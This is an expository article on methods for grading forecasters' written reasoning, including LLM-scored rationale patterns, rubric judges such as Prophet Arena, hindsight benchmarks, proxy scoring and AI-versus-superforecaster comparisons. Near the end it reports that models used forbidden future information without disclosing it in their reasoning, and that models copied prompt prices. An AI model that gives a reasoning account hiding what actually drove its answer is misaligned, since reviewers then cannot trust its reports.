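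The composite is more useful for people without a record. Karvetski and colleagues note that it needs only one written rationale, while a record can take months to build. But the 0.55 depends on having at least five rationales from the same person. For a single rationale, the figure in the first column is 0.16. The composite's real advantage over a track record is speed, since a manager could have a new analyst write ten rationales in a week and score them all before any of the questions resolve.

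The composite can also help choose whose forecasts to include in a crowd. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each question and tried keeping only the best twenty or ten by each indicator. Ranking people by their past accuracy or average composite improved the group's forecast most clearly. Ranking the thirty forecasts by their own composites did little, particularly when the group's forecast was the median. That ranking mostly removes bad forecasts, and the median already limits their effect. So an organisation that takes the median of its analysts' forecasts would gain little from scoring each rationale first.

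### What human readers reward

Most organisations have people, not software, read the reasoning. In the tournament's last season, forecasters rated rationales from others who had answered the same questions. They used a five-point scale based on CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from the tournament's training that begins with comparison classes and includes hunting for information and considering other perspectives. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales.

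The average rating had a correlation of 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the composite on the same rationales. The ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. The raters tended to like facts and dislike gut feelings, and the outcomes supported both preferences. But they gave far too much weight to length and almost none to extreme confidence, which was the clearest sign of an inaccurate forecast in the data.

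*Assessing objective recommendation quality through political forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) had already found that forecasters favoured comments that mentioned business deals or material things, even though these comments were no more useful than others. It also found that comments with more complex sentences were associated with actual improvements in forecasts.

The comparison between the composite and the human raters was uneven. The raters saw the rationale but not the probability, so they couldn't notice that "definitely" didn't fit an 80%. They were judging how useful a rationale was as a tip, which isn't quite the same as judging the forecast. The composite's weights had also been fitted to the outcomes of three earlier seasons, while the raters' preferences hadn't been fitted to any. For forecasters' accuracy over the season, the raters came much closer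 to the composite, with 0.40 against 0.50. That comparison included only 141 forecasters, so the difference could be due to chance.

The raters also disagreed with one another. Among pairs of raters who had scored at least a hundred of the same rationales, the average correlation between their scores was only 0.33. So when someone relies on one colleague's impression of a rationale, another colleague would often disagree with it.

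### Questions the model could not have memorised

All these forecasts were about events between 2011 and 2015, and GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023. If memorized outcomes influenced GPT-4o's scores, the composite might only appear to predict those outcomes.

Karvetski and colleagues checked this with newer forecasts from an experiment on teamwork. The questions resolved in summer 2025, well after the model's cutoff. Forecasters gave ranges of values instead of probabilities, so the researchers reworded five of the patterns and measured accuracy by ranking each forecast against the others on the same question. They kept the weights from the old tournament.

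| Method | Individual forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, weights from the old tournament | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Human ratings of helpfulness | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The composite did nearly as well as it had in the tournament, where the figures were 0.19 and 0.51, so memorised outcomes can't explain most of the result. Weights from one group of forecasters also seem to be usable for another, which matters to anyone with rationales to score but no resolved questions of their own.

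This time the human ratings did slightly better on individual forecasts. These raters rated how much a rationale helped them update their own forecast, instead of comparing it with a checklist, and that may be a better question. They still preferred long rationales, with a correlation of 0.53 between the ratings and the square root of the word count. The ratings and the composite overlapped only a little, and the published correlations imply that the best combination of the two would have reached about 0.22. In the old tournament, adding the human ratings would barely have changed the composite's 0.23.

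The new set contains 42,809 rationales but only 24 questions. One surprising outcome can favour everyone who leaned the same way, so the gap between 0.16 and 0.19 might easily reverse with another 24 questions. Both sets also come from forecasting studies in which people knew they would be scored. Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the patterns work for intelligence reports, investment memos or medical recommendations.

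### Changing the model or the prompt

Karvetski and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score all the rationales again, since the weights would be of little use with other models if the scores depended heavily on which model produced them. The new composite correlated at 0.15 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and 0.54 with the accuracy of forecasters, compared with 0.19 and 0.51 for GPT-4o. Averaging the two models' scores gave 0.19 and 0.55, hardly better than the best single model in each case.

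The two models agreed less closely on the individual patterns. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.59 across all sixty. The models mostly agreed on whether a forecaster had cited a poll, used statistics or sided with a teammate, but they barely agreed on some other patterns. A composite score can still be reliable because it adds up many marks, and errors in some of them partly cancel out. A reader who wants to quote a single mark, for instance to tell Ann that she shows confirmation bias, should first check whether a second model gives the same one.

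Small changes to the prompt had little effect on the scores. When the researchers shuffled the order of the patterns, GPT-4o gave the same score 89.5% of the time. When they stopped having it repeat each pattern's name next to the score, agreement fell to 82%. These percentages overstate the model's consistency, because most patterns are absent from most rationales and 0 is often an easy answer.

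When GPT-4o scored one pattern at a time instead of all sixty together, only 59.6% of its scores on a sample of 500 rationales stayed the same. The pattern *Forecaster Error* means that the forecaster made a mistake in turning the reasoning into a number, for example by calling an event unlikely and then giving it a high probability. GPT-4o reported such errors in fewer than 1% of rationales when it saw all sixty patterns together. When it saw only this one, it gave the top score to 473 of the 500 rationales and reported a clear mismatch between forecast and rationale in 497.

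Karvetski and colleagues suggest that the full list helps the model distinguish related patterns. When the list includes *Forecast and Rationale Align*, the model has to choose between calling the forecast and rationale consistent or inconsistent. The description of an error on its own may work like a leading question. If Ann asked GPT-4o "Is there a mismatch between my reasoning and my number?", she would very likely get the answer yes. She would do better to ask about several strengths and weaknesses at once, including the opposite of whatever she suspects. Gemini 2.5 Flash was steadier, with 75% of its scores unchanged, so the problem varies between models.

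### Writing to please the checklist

Nobody in the tournament knew about the sixty patterns, which the researchers wrote up a decade later. But if a company scored its analysts this way, they would learn what earned a high score and write accordingly.

Ann could do this by changing "It will definitely get through" to "It will probably get through before the year ends". The new sentence no longer sounds too confident, fits her 80% forecast, and mentions the deadline. If her scores on *Extreme Confidence* and *Forecast and Rationale Align* move to the average, her composite rises from −0.097 to −0.055, close to that of a typical forecast. She still has the wrong base rate and says 80%, so her Brier score will not change. A chatbot could make the same edits to every rationale in the company within minutes.

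The composite is now useful mainly for identifying the worst forecasts. The damage would be greatest there, because the people who write those forecasts have the most to gain from tidying up their text.

The tournament included something close to an experiment on this in its fourth year, when the organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged by how well their rationales followed the CHAMPS KNOW checklist, not by their accuracy. The table uses data that Karvetski and colleagues published in 2022 to compare these forecasters with others who had the same training. Accuracy is in standard deviations, and higher is better.

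| Group | Words per rationale | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 46 | 0.01 |
| Individuals judged on the checklist | 62 | 0.00 |
| Teams | 54 | 0.21 |
| Teams judged on the checklist | 73 | 0.18 |

People who expected to be judged on the checklist wrote about a third more but were no more accurate. An analysis of all four years together, however, links judging people on the checklist with 21 extra words and a gain in accuracy of 0.04. The gain from training was about twice as large, and the gain from working in a team was more than four times as large.

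Training can also change what forecasters write without visibly changing their accuracy. In the 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 new forecasters whom the organisers had randomly chosen for training in probability with 199 who had none. The trained group scored higher on five patterns, including *Statistical Reasoning* and *Fact Based*, which the course taught. Their accuracy was nearly the same as the untrained group's (−0.12 against −0.13). A sample of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the larger analysis from 2022 did find one. Four of the five patterns have no weight in the composite, and *Statistical Reasoning* has almost none, so higher scores on them would barely have raised anyone's composite.

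These results bear on a main limitation that Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge, which is that their work shows correlation but not causation. Good forecasters may mention deadlines because they think carefully about time, and a careless forecaster who adds a deadline won't necessarily become more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues also note that rationales are imperfect records of thinking, since people leave things out and sometimes invent their reasons afterwards. They propose an experiment to train people in particular patterns and then measure both their rationales and their accuracy.

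Some ways of trying to raise the score would also improve the forecast. If Ann notices that "definitely" doesn't fit 80%, she might ask which of the two she believes and change the number. If she looks for evidence against the bill to avoid a mark for confirmation bias, she may discover that most bills die in committee. But a score calculated from the text alone gives her the same credit for a cosmetic edit. A company that wanted to keep using the patterns would have to re-estimate their weights on new outcomes from time to time and drop any patterns its analysts had learned to imitate.

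## Asking a model to rate reasoning on a rubric

Karvetski and colleagues could use tens of thousands of resolved forecasts to decide how much each pattern should count. Few people have that much data, and most instead write down what they think good reasoning looks like, paste it into a prompt, and ask a model for scores out of five. Whoever writes the rubric decides what counts and how much, and the outcomes of the questions play no part unless somebody later compares the scores with them.

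### From criteria to an average

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which language models forecast live questions from the betting exchange Kalshi. Every model receives the same news summaries and market prices. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, then uses a detailed rubric to rate each model's reasoning from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

The rubric is anchored, meaning it describes every level in words so that the judge doesn't have to guess what a score means. For the use of sources, a 4 allows exactly one minor flaw, such as citing a secondary source when a primary one was available. A 3 means several significant weaknesses, such as broken links or poor sources treated as authoritative.

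Suppose Ann submits her earlier rationale for the housing bill, in which she cites a base rate of four-fifths, mentions that the sponsor is popular and uses the word "definitely". The marks below are invented.

| Criterion | What a 5 requires | Ann's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Sources used | A direct, authoritative source for every fact | 1 |
| Evidence extracted | All the critical evidence, correctly ranked by importance | 2 |
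| Combination and weighting | Step-by-step reasoning with a number for each weight | 2 |
| Uncertainties and counterpoints | Several specific uncertainties and their effect on the probability | 1 |
| Mapping to final probabilities | Probabilities that a reader can derive from the evidence | 4 |

Her average is 2.0. The criterion in the last row concerns only whether a reader can trace the number. Her 80% follows directly from four-fifths, so she scores a 4 even though that base rate is wrong for a bill in committee. She loses a point because "definitely" doesn't fit 80%.

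Suppose a chatbot rewrites the rationale. The new version links to the official voting record, puts 90% of the weight on the base rate and 10% on the sponsor, and lists three things that could delay the bill, with an estimate of how much each matters. The forecast is still 80%. This version could earn a 5 on four of the criteria. Even if the judge gives it a 2 for evidence because the base rate is wrong, the average is 4.4.

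An equal-weighted average lets good citations offset a fatal error, so anyone using the score should look at the lowest mark before the average. They should also check what the rubric leaves out. For example, none of Prophet Arena's five criteria mentions base rates or the resolution criteria, so a user who cares about those has to add them.

To make the marks more reliable, the researchers also gave the judge a human expert's evaluation of an unrelated forecast as an example and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to 0. This setting makes repeated marks more consistent, but they can still be wrong.

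### Rating one forecast or comparing two

Prophet Arena's judge rates one forecast at a time. A judge that compares two forecasts on the same question can't give nearly everything a 4, because it has to pick the better one. But the better forecast may still be poor, and the number of pairs to compare grows quickly, reaching 190 for twenty forecasts.

The order of the two texts can also affect the choice. If a judge picks the better text in 70% of pairs and whichever comes first in the other 30%, the better text wins every time it comes first but only 70% of the time it comes second. Running each pair in both orders reveals this bias because the verdict flips in 30% of pairs, which should then count as ties. Choosing the order at random needs only one run per pair and spreads the bias evenly over many pairs, but each individual verdict is still as unreliable as before.

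A judge that rates one text at a time has no second text to favour, but the arrangement of the rubric can still affect its scores. GPT-4o changed many of its scores when Karvetski and colleagues asked about one pattern at a time, so the score for one criterion depends partly on the other criteria in the prompt. Dropping half of a tested rubric to save money may therefore change the remaining scores.

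A preference for length is harder to deal with. Human raters in the IARPA tournament preferred long rationales, though these were hardly more accurate than short ones, and a rubric can give a model the same preference. A rationale earns full marks in Prophet Arena only if it sources every fact, weighs each piece of evidence and explores several uncertainties, which takes many sentences. The benchmark's ordinary prompt limits rationales to three sentences, so the researchers used a different prompt to get fuller reasoning for the judge.

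A user can test for length bias by padding a rationale with sentences that repeat its existing points. If the mark rises, the judge is rewarding length. A rise after the author adds a relevant fact is not evidence of bias. Giving all forecasters the same word limit removes most of the problem when comparing their forecasts.

### Judged reasoning and accuracy in Prophet Arena

The researchers published reasoning scores for eleven models and settings. The table sets them beside the same models' Brier scores, where lower is better.

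| Model | Reasoning score (out of 5) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| o3 | 3.81 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.73 | 0.193 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 3.73 | 0.187 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.61 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.83 | 0.208 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 0.198 |
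| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.219 |

GPT-5 at its highest setting ranked first for both reasoning and accuracy, and the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.89 (1 would mean the same order). The judge's ratings therefore reflect something related to accuracy. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, ranked its own reasoning eighth, so the ratings were not simply biased towards its own work.

Part of the agreement comes from the gap between strong and weak models, since the same three models are at the bottom of both rankings. Among the four stronger models that OpenAI did not make, the two rankings have no correlation. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks second of the four for reasoning and last for Brier score, while Grok 4 ranks third for reasoning and first for Brier score. Four models are too few to support a conclusion, and their Brier scores have margins of error of 0.005 to 0.007. The judge also read forecasts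 on only 100 events, while the Brier scores cover 1,367.

The three GPT-5 settings are easier to compare because they use the same underlying model. More effort greatly raised the mark for combining evidence, from 3.26 to 3.69 and then to 4.14, but accuracy improved little, if at all. The Brier score went from 0.188 to 0.187 and then to 0.184, an improvement smaller than the margin of error.

One reason may be that every model saw the market price. A forecaster who copied the price and wrote no reasoning would have scored 0.187, ahead of nine of the eleven entries. With such a strong hint, better reasoning had little room to improve the forecast.

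*LLM-as-a-Prophet* concludes that some models forecast worse than others mainly because they are worse at combining evidence and turning it into a probability. The scores can't establish that, because a more capable model will probably write better explanations and make better forecasts whether or not the explanations affect the forecasts.

These are also forecaster-level results, because each row averages one model's work over many questions. In the IARPA data, the link between rationales and accuracy was much weaker for individual forecasts. A correlation of 0.89 across eleven averages might help somebody choose a model, but it doesn't show whether a forecast rated 4.2 is more likely to be right than the same model's forecast rated 3.4.

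### Agreement "within one point"

To check the judge, the researchers had people mark 170 pieces of reasoning with the same rubric. The raters did not know which model had written the text or what marks the judge had given. On every criterion, over 94% of their marks were within one point of the judge's.

That sounds like close agreement, but most of the averages in Prophet Arena lie between 3 and 4. If both raters give only 3s and 4s, they can never differ by more than a point, even if neither has read the text. Suppose two people hand out marks at random, giving a 3 or a 4 each 47% of the time, and a 2 or a 5 each 3% of the time. They differ by two points or more only when one gives a 2 and the other a 4 or 5, or one gives a 5 and the other a 3:

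2 × (0.03 × 0.47 + 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.47) = 0.058

They agree within one point 94% of the time.

The published average gap is more informative. Human and judge differed by 0.42 points on average, whereas the two random raters would differ by 0.62. So the judge probably agreed with people more than chance would explain, though the real marks may have had a different spread from the invented ones. A correlation or Cohen's κ would be a better measure of agreement, because raters can't raise either one just by bunching their marks together. OpenEP, a 2024 benchmark of open-ended predictions, reported a rank correlation of about 0.45 between its automated scores and those of human raters. That figure isn't comparable with the 94%, because the two measure different things and the same judge could achieve both.

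### Comparing the reasoning with later events

Prophet Arena's criteria describe how reasoning should look and do not refer to what happened later. Two benchmarks from 2026 use hindsight instead.

In *WorldReasoner*, Chi and colleagues count reasoning as good if it names the events that turned out to matter. After a question has resolved, one model gathers articles and explains the outcome, and another turns the explanation into a map of dated events. Each event's score is its rated impact on the outcome multiplied by the model's confidence in that impact, and the five highest-scoring events become the reference. A program then looks for these events in the causal map that the forecasting model made beforehand. Two events match if their wording is similar and their dates are no more than seven days apart. The reasoning score therefore doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the argument, although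 models wrote the reference.

People recruited online checked 492 of the reference events and approved 68%. They rejected 23% because the event was invented, had the wrong date or did not appear in the cited article, and left the rest undecided. A forecaster can therefore lose marks for not mentioning an invented event.

Chi and colleagues don't report how many correct forecasts rested on bad reasoning, but their averages give a minimum for how many matched none of the key events. Models that could search and had to map the causes made 338 correct forecasts, which matched an average of 10.8% of the five key events per question, or 0.54 events. The share that matched none is smallest if no forecast matched more than one event, so it is at least 46%. The incorrect forecasts matched 8.0% on average, so at least 60% of them matched none.

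These results don't show that nearly half of the correct forecasts were lucky. A looser matching method that recognised paraphrases raised recovery across all forecasts from 9.8% to 14.2%. Some key events may also have happened after the forecast date, so a model could only have guessed at them. A good forecast also may not depend on particular events. If Ann had written that most bills in committee die there, she would have given a sound reason for a low probability without matching anything on the map.

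The cited articles differed more clearly between correct and incorrect forecasts. In correct forecasts, 62.6% of them also appeared in the evidence collected after the resolution, compared with 48.0% in incorrect ones. But when models searched without drawing a map, the figures were 63.7% and 61.5%, so citing relevant articles barely indicated a correct forecast.

In *TFRBench*, Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) deal with forecasts of numbers, such as solar power output, taxi trips and share prices. They count reasoning as valid if it resembles a reference explanation. To create the references, they first had a search model look for relevant events in the past and in the period to be forecast. A second model wrote several explanations that drew on those events, and a third turned each explanation into numbers without seeing the true values. If the best attempt failed, the system generated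 feedback and tried again, up to three rounds in all.

An explanation became a reference only if its forecast beat a simple rule that repeats the last seasonal cycle. The explanation also had to score at least 4 out of 5 for consistency with the numbers. Of 9,819 samples, 5,379 produced a usable reference.

When a system writes several explanations and keeps the one with the most accurate forecast, it can keep a wrong explanation whose forecast happened to be accurate. Ahamed and colleagues meant the consistency score as a second check, but their prompt included the size of the forecast's error and tied each score level to it. A small error could therefore help an explanation on both checks. They don't estimate how many references with bad reasoning passed this way.

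A Gemini 3 Pro judge compares other models' reasoning with the finished references and scores it from 1 to 5 on relevance to the domain, forecasting correctness, relevant events and consistency between logic and numbers. Reasoning that is relevant to the domain can still support a poor forecast. On Apple's share price, Gemini 3 Pro's own reasoning averaged 5.0 for relevance to the domain but only 3.3 for forecasting correctness when it also had to predict coming events.

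| Benchmark | What counts as good reasoning | How hindsight enters |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena | Meets five written criteria | No criterion refers to it |
| *WorldReasoner* | Names the events that later proved important | Through a map drawn up after resolution |
| *TFRBench* | Resembles an explanation that led to a good forecast | Through references written with knowledge of later events and selected for accuracy |

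Ahamed and colleagues report that models with higher judge scores also made smaller forecasting errors, and they treat this as evidence that good reasoning drives accuracy. Part of the relationship follows from the design, because one of the four scores is for forecasting correctness and the references were selected for leading to accurate forecasts. A fairer test would leave out the correctness score and check whether the other three still predict the error.

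### Whether the reasoning produced the forecast

All three benchmarks grade the reasoning a model wrote, which may not be how it reached its forecast. A model could settle on 70% because the market price is 70%, then write an explanation based on polling, and the judge would grade that explanation.

Prophet Arena offers a partial check by comparing forecasts made under the longer reasoning prompt with those made under the ordinary one. The Brier scores of twelve models and settings changed by less than 0.02 in either direction. The researchers call the differences insignificant and suggest that the longer text served mainly as a structured summary. If so, the judge was grading a write-up that did little to improve the forecast. But the models may still have reasoned their way to the number before writing the summary, and similar average scores don't prove that the individual probabilities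 stayed the same.

Li, Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that written reasoning can omit an important influence. They told models to ignore later events, but the models still benefited from information about those events and hardly ever mentioned it in their reasoning. A judge reading those explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the models had used it.

In *TFRBench*, a separate model works out the numbers from the explanation and the past data, so the explanation does help produce the forecast. Giving models the reference explanations raised the share of forecasts that beat the simple rule from about 40% to 57% on average. This shows that an explanation can add useful information to a forecast. It is weaker evidence for the value of reasoning in ordinary use, because the reference explanations included information about later events that no real forecaster would have.

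Without that knowledge, writing out the reasoning sometimes made forecasts less accurate. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's error on solar power from 1.04 to 0.83 but raised its error on Amazon's share price from 0.72 to 1.11, on a scale where a value below 1 means the forecast beat the simple rule. Ahamed and colleagues call this problem narrative bias, meaning that the model invents causes for mostly random movements and then forecasts as if those causes were real. In *WorldReasoner*, models that had to map the causes were also slightly less accurate than models that only searched (64.4% against 68.8%).

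Ann can borrow the idea from *TFRBench* to test a rationale. She removes the 80% from the text, along with any wording that reveals it, and asks a fresh model what probability the remaining argument supports. If several runs give about 40%, the argument doesn't explain her number, and she would learn little about the forecast from a high mark for the argument. If they give about 80%, the argument supports her number, though she might still have chosen the number before finding the argument.

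### Three standards for checking a judge

Anyone who presents a model's ratings as evidence should be able to say how they tested the model. They can compare its ratings with human ratings, reference reasoning or outcomes, but success on one test doesn't imply success on another.

Agreement with human ratings shows that a model can replace the raters. In *TFRBench*, Ahamed and colleagues report a correlation of 0.70 between their judge and a panel of experts, which is stronger evidence than agreement within one point. An organisation that already trusts its reviewers could use such a judge to save their time. But the human ratings that Karvetski and colleagues analysed had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, so a judge that reproduced them perfectly would have been almost useless for finding accurate forecasts.

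Reference reasoning can show whether the judge model detects a particular error or omission. It works best when someone knows the right answer for certain, such as when an evaluator plants an arithmetic error and checks whether the model finds it. A reference for a whole argument is less reliable, because two forecasters can reach the same sensible probability through different reasoning. A judge that scores arguments by their similarity to the reference will penalise the forecaster whose reasoning differs from it.

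Checking whether higher marks go with more accurate forecasts requires comparing the marks with outcomes. This test works only if the judge gave its marks without knowing the outcomes. Even then, it can't show that the reasoning was valid, since a lucky guess can earn the same Brier score as a sound argument. None of the three benchmarks reports how well its reasoning scores predict the accuracy of individual forecasts about events.

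Prophet Arena has the data for such a test, but its 100 judged events would give only a rough estimate of the correlation. If the true correlation were 0.19, as in the IARPA tournament, an estimate from 100 independent forecasts would typically be off by about 0.1. Including eleven models' forecasts on the same events would help less than having that many independent forecasts, because one surprising result can worsen the scores of all eleven models.

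## Comparing the forecast with the model's own probability

A judge that reads Ann's argument may respond to its length, its polish or its author. She can avoid all of this by not showing the model her argument. Instead she gives it the question about the housing bill and has it work out a probability of its own, which she then compares with her 80%. Her request might read:

> Estimate the probability that the question below resolves as yes under its criteria. Search for evidence, but don't use betting odds or other people's forecasts. Start from a base rate, explain how this case differs from it, and end with a single number.

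Repeated runs give different numbers, so she should ask in several new conversations and take the median. Suppose the median is 15%. Flattery can't explain that number, because the conversations didn't mention that she had made a forecast. The model also had to find its own evidence, so it could use facts missing from her rationale, such as how many bills die in committee.

### The grade that a disagreement implies

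If the model is right, Ann can calculate how much her forecast will cost her without waiting for the outcome. Call her probability *p* and the model's *q*. If the event really has probability *q*, her expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term, *q*(1 − *q*), is the best possible average score, which a forecaster gets by saying exactly *q*. The other term, (*p* − *q*)², is the penalty for differing from the right probability. It is zero only when *p* equals *q*, which is why *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) lists the Brier score as strictly proper.

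| Gap between *p* and *q* | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 |
| 10 points | 0.01 |
| 20 points (80% against 60%) | 0.04 |
| 40 points | 0.16 |
| 65 points (80% against 15%) | 0.42 |

Because the penalty grows with the square of the gap between the forecast and the model's probability, a disagreement of five points is hardly worth discussing. In the IARPA tournament, the worst-scoring ninth of forecasts trailed the crowd by an average of less than a third of Ann's 0.42.

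### When the model's probability is wrong too

The model's 15% won't be exactly right. Call the right probability *r*, which nobody knows. Ann's real shortfall is then (*p* − *r*)², and over many questions her grade averages out as follows:

average (*p* − *q*)² = Ann's average shortfall + the model's average shortfall − 2 × average of (*p* − *r*)(*q* − *r*)

If the model's errors average zero and are unrelated to Ann's, the last term disappears. The model's error then adds the same amount to the grade of everyone who answers the same questions. A model that is typically ten percentage points off makes each of their grades 0.01 worse but still ranks them correctly in the long run.

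The ranking goes wrong when the forecaster's errors are related to the model's. If Ann and the model rely on the same misleading article, they will err in the same direction and her grade will be too good. Her grade will also be too good if she consulted a chatbot before settling on 80%.

The comparison can't show who is wrong on a single question, because (*p* − *q*)² is the same whichever probability is treated as correct. If two forecasters each miss the right probability by about ten points, independently of each other, they will typically disagree by about fourteen points. A gap of that size between Ann and a good model is therefore no reason to think she made a mistake.

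Researchers developed this scoring method before language models could forecast well. In 2017, Witkowski and colleagues proposed proxy scoring, which applies an ordinary scoring rule to a stand-in probability instead of the outcome. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that these scores reflect accuracy if the stand-in is an unbiased estimate of the true probability. Witkowski and colleagues recommended using the group's average forecast as the stand-in, moved further from 50% because averages tend to be too cautious.

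Proxy scoring gives people a reason to report honestly if they expect others to do the same and the group's forecast to be better than their own. But someone who expects the group to be wrong would score better by matching the group's forecast. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

Karger and colleagues proposed a related method, reciprocal scoring, in 2021. It rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say, so it can be used for questions that won't resolve for decades, if ever.

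Grading a forecast by its distance from a language model's own probability takes little effort, but forecasters can easily exploit it. If a company graded its analysts this way, they could ask the same model first and submit its answer. They would get excellent grades without telling the company anything it couldn't learn from the model.

### How accurate AI forecasters are now

The best AI systems now forecast short-range yes-or-no questions about as well as very good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks this with ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments. Its dataset questions come from statistical series such as inflation rates, and its market questions from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

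In October 2025, superforecasters still outperformed language models. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model. A forecaster who always missed the right probability by 14 percentage points would score 0.02 worse than one who always gave the right probability.

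By July 2026 the difference in accuracy between AI models and superforecasters had nearly disappeared, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, also became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A test of whether the system was as accurate as the superforecasters gave p = 0.41, so the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but a small real difference could produce the same result.

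On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. But the Hindustan Times points out that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Metaculus's FutureEval competition uses a stronger human team. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

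| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals (0 means equal) |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The best individuals were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity on ForecastBench. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions in very little time.

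The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. This is less of a problem for FutureEval because its professionals forecast in the same season as the bots. Good Judgment said Metaculus' professionals were still leading "by a large margin", but they did not in either 2026 season.

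Its complaint about the questions is harder to rebut. ForecastBench's market questions include "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?", which has little in common with the unprecedented situations that Good Judgment's clients ask about. The question about Ann's bill probably falls in between, since past bills provide a base rate but the politics of this one may be unusual.

### Questions on which nobody has shown parity

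All these results concern questions that resolve fairly soon. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes several kinds of question on which the accuracy of AI systems is still unclear, including conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

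Causal questions are even harder. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a correct conditional forecast could link their victory to a bad economy that they did not cause. The Institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Researchers can't do this in the real world, so a model's estimate of whether a law would reduce rents is a much weaker basis for comparison than its estimate of whether the law will pass.

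Long-range forecasts have the same problem, because the Metaculus Cup covers about four months and competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI forecasting company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge in long-range forecasting.

Alexander also reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year. Someone who said 50% would have received a penalty of 0.20 when scored against that 5%, even if 50% was closer to the truth. Proxy scoring doesn't work with this kind of bias, because the bias penalises the better forecasters and doesn't average out over many questions.

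### Forecasting systems and ordinary chatbots

The systems that win these competitions do much more than answer a prompt. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final number. Mantic gives its system paywalled datasets that ordinary chatbots can't easily reach.

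Such a system can be inexpensive to build. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the one that won the September cup. He beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

Alexander thinks general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. An earlier post on his blog, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, put the gap at nine months and noted that this estimate was about nine months old. Either figure suggests that a current chatbot could provide a useful comparison for a forecast if it searches properly, but a quick reply from memory may be nearly worthless.

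*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) uses ForecastBench results to give some idea of how bad such a reply can be. ForecastBench runs basic models without search or other tools and scores their accuracy on a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. These models scored 51.5 on market questions. The figure pools many runs, so the newest models may do better, but a model without news has little to go on when the question is about this month's politics.

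Specialised systems have weaknesses too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that they are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. But he says they can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, and he considers them close to human performance.

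Ann could get a forecast from FutureSearch in ten minutes for a few dollars, whereas one from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000. Some comparisons are free, such as Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which lists probabilities from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side, along with the AI systems' reasoning.

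If somebody tells Ann that an AI gave a probability of 15%, she should ask which system it was, when it answered, whether it searched, and what information it was given.

### Copied forecasts

A model may copy its probability from the prompt instead of estimating it. On market questions, ForecastBench's prompts can include the market price from about ten days before the forecast is due, and Bastani and colleagues found that several models repeated it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts and a median distance from them of half a percentage point. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

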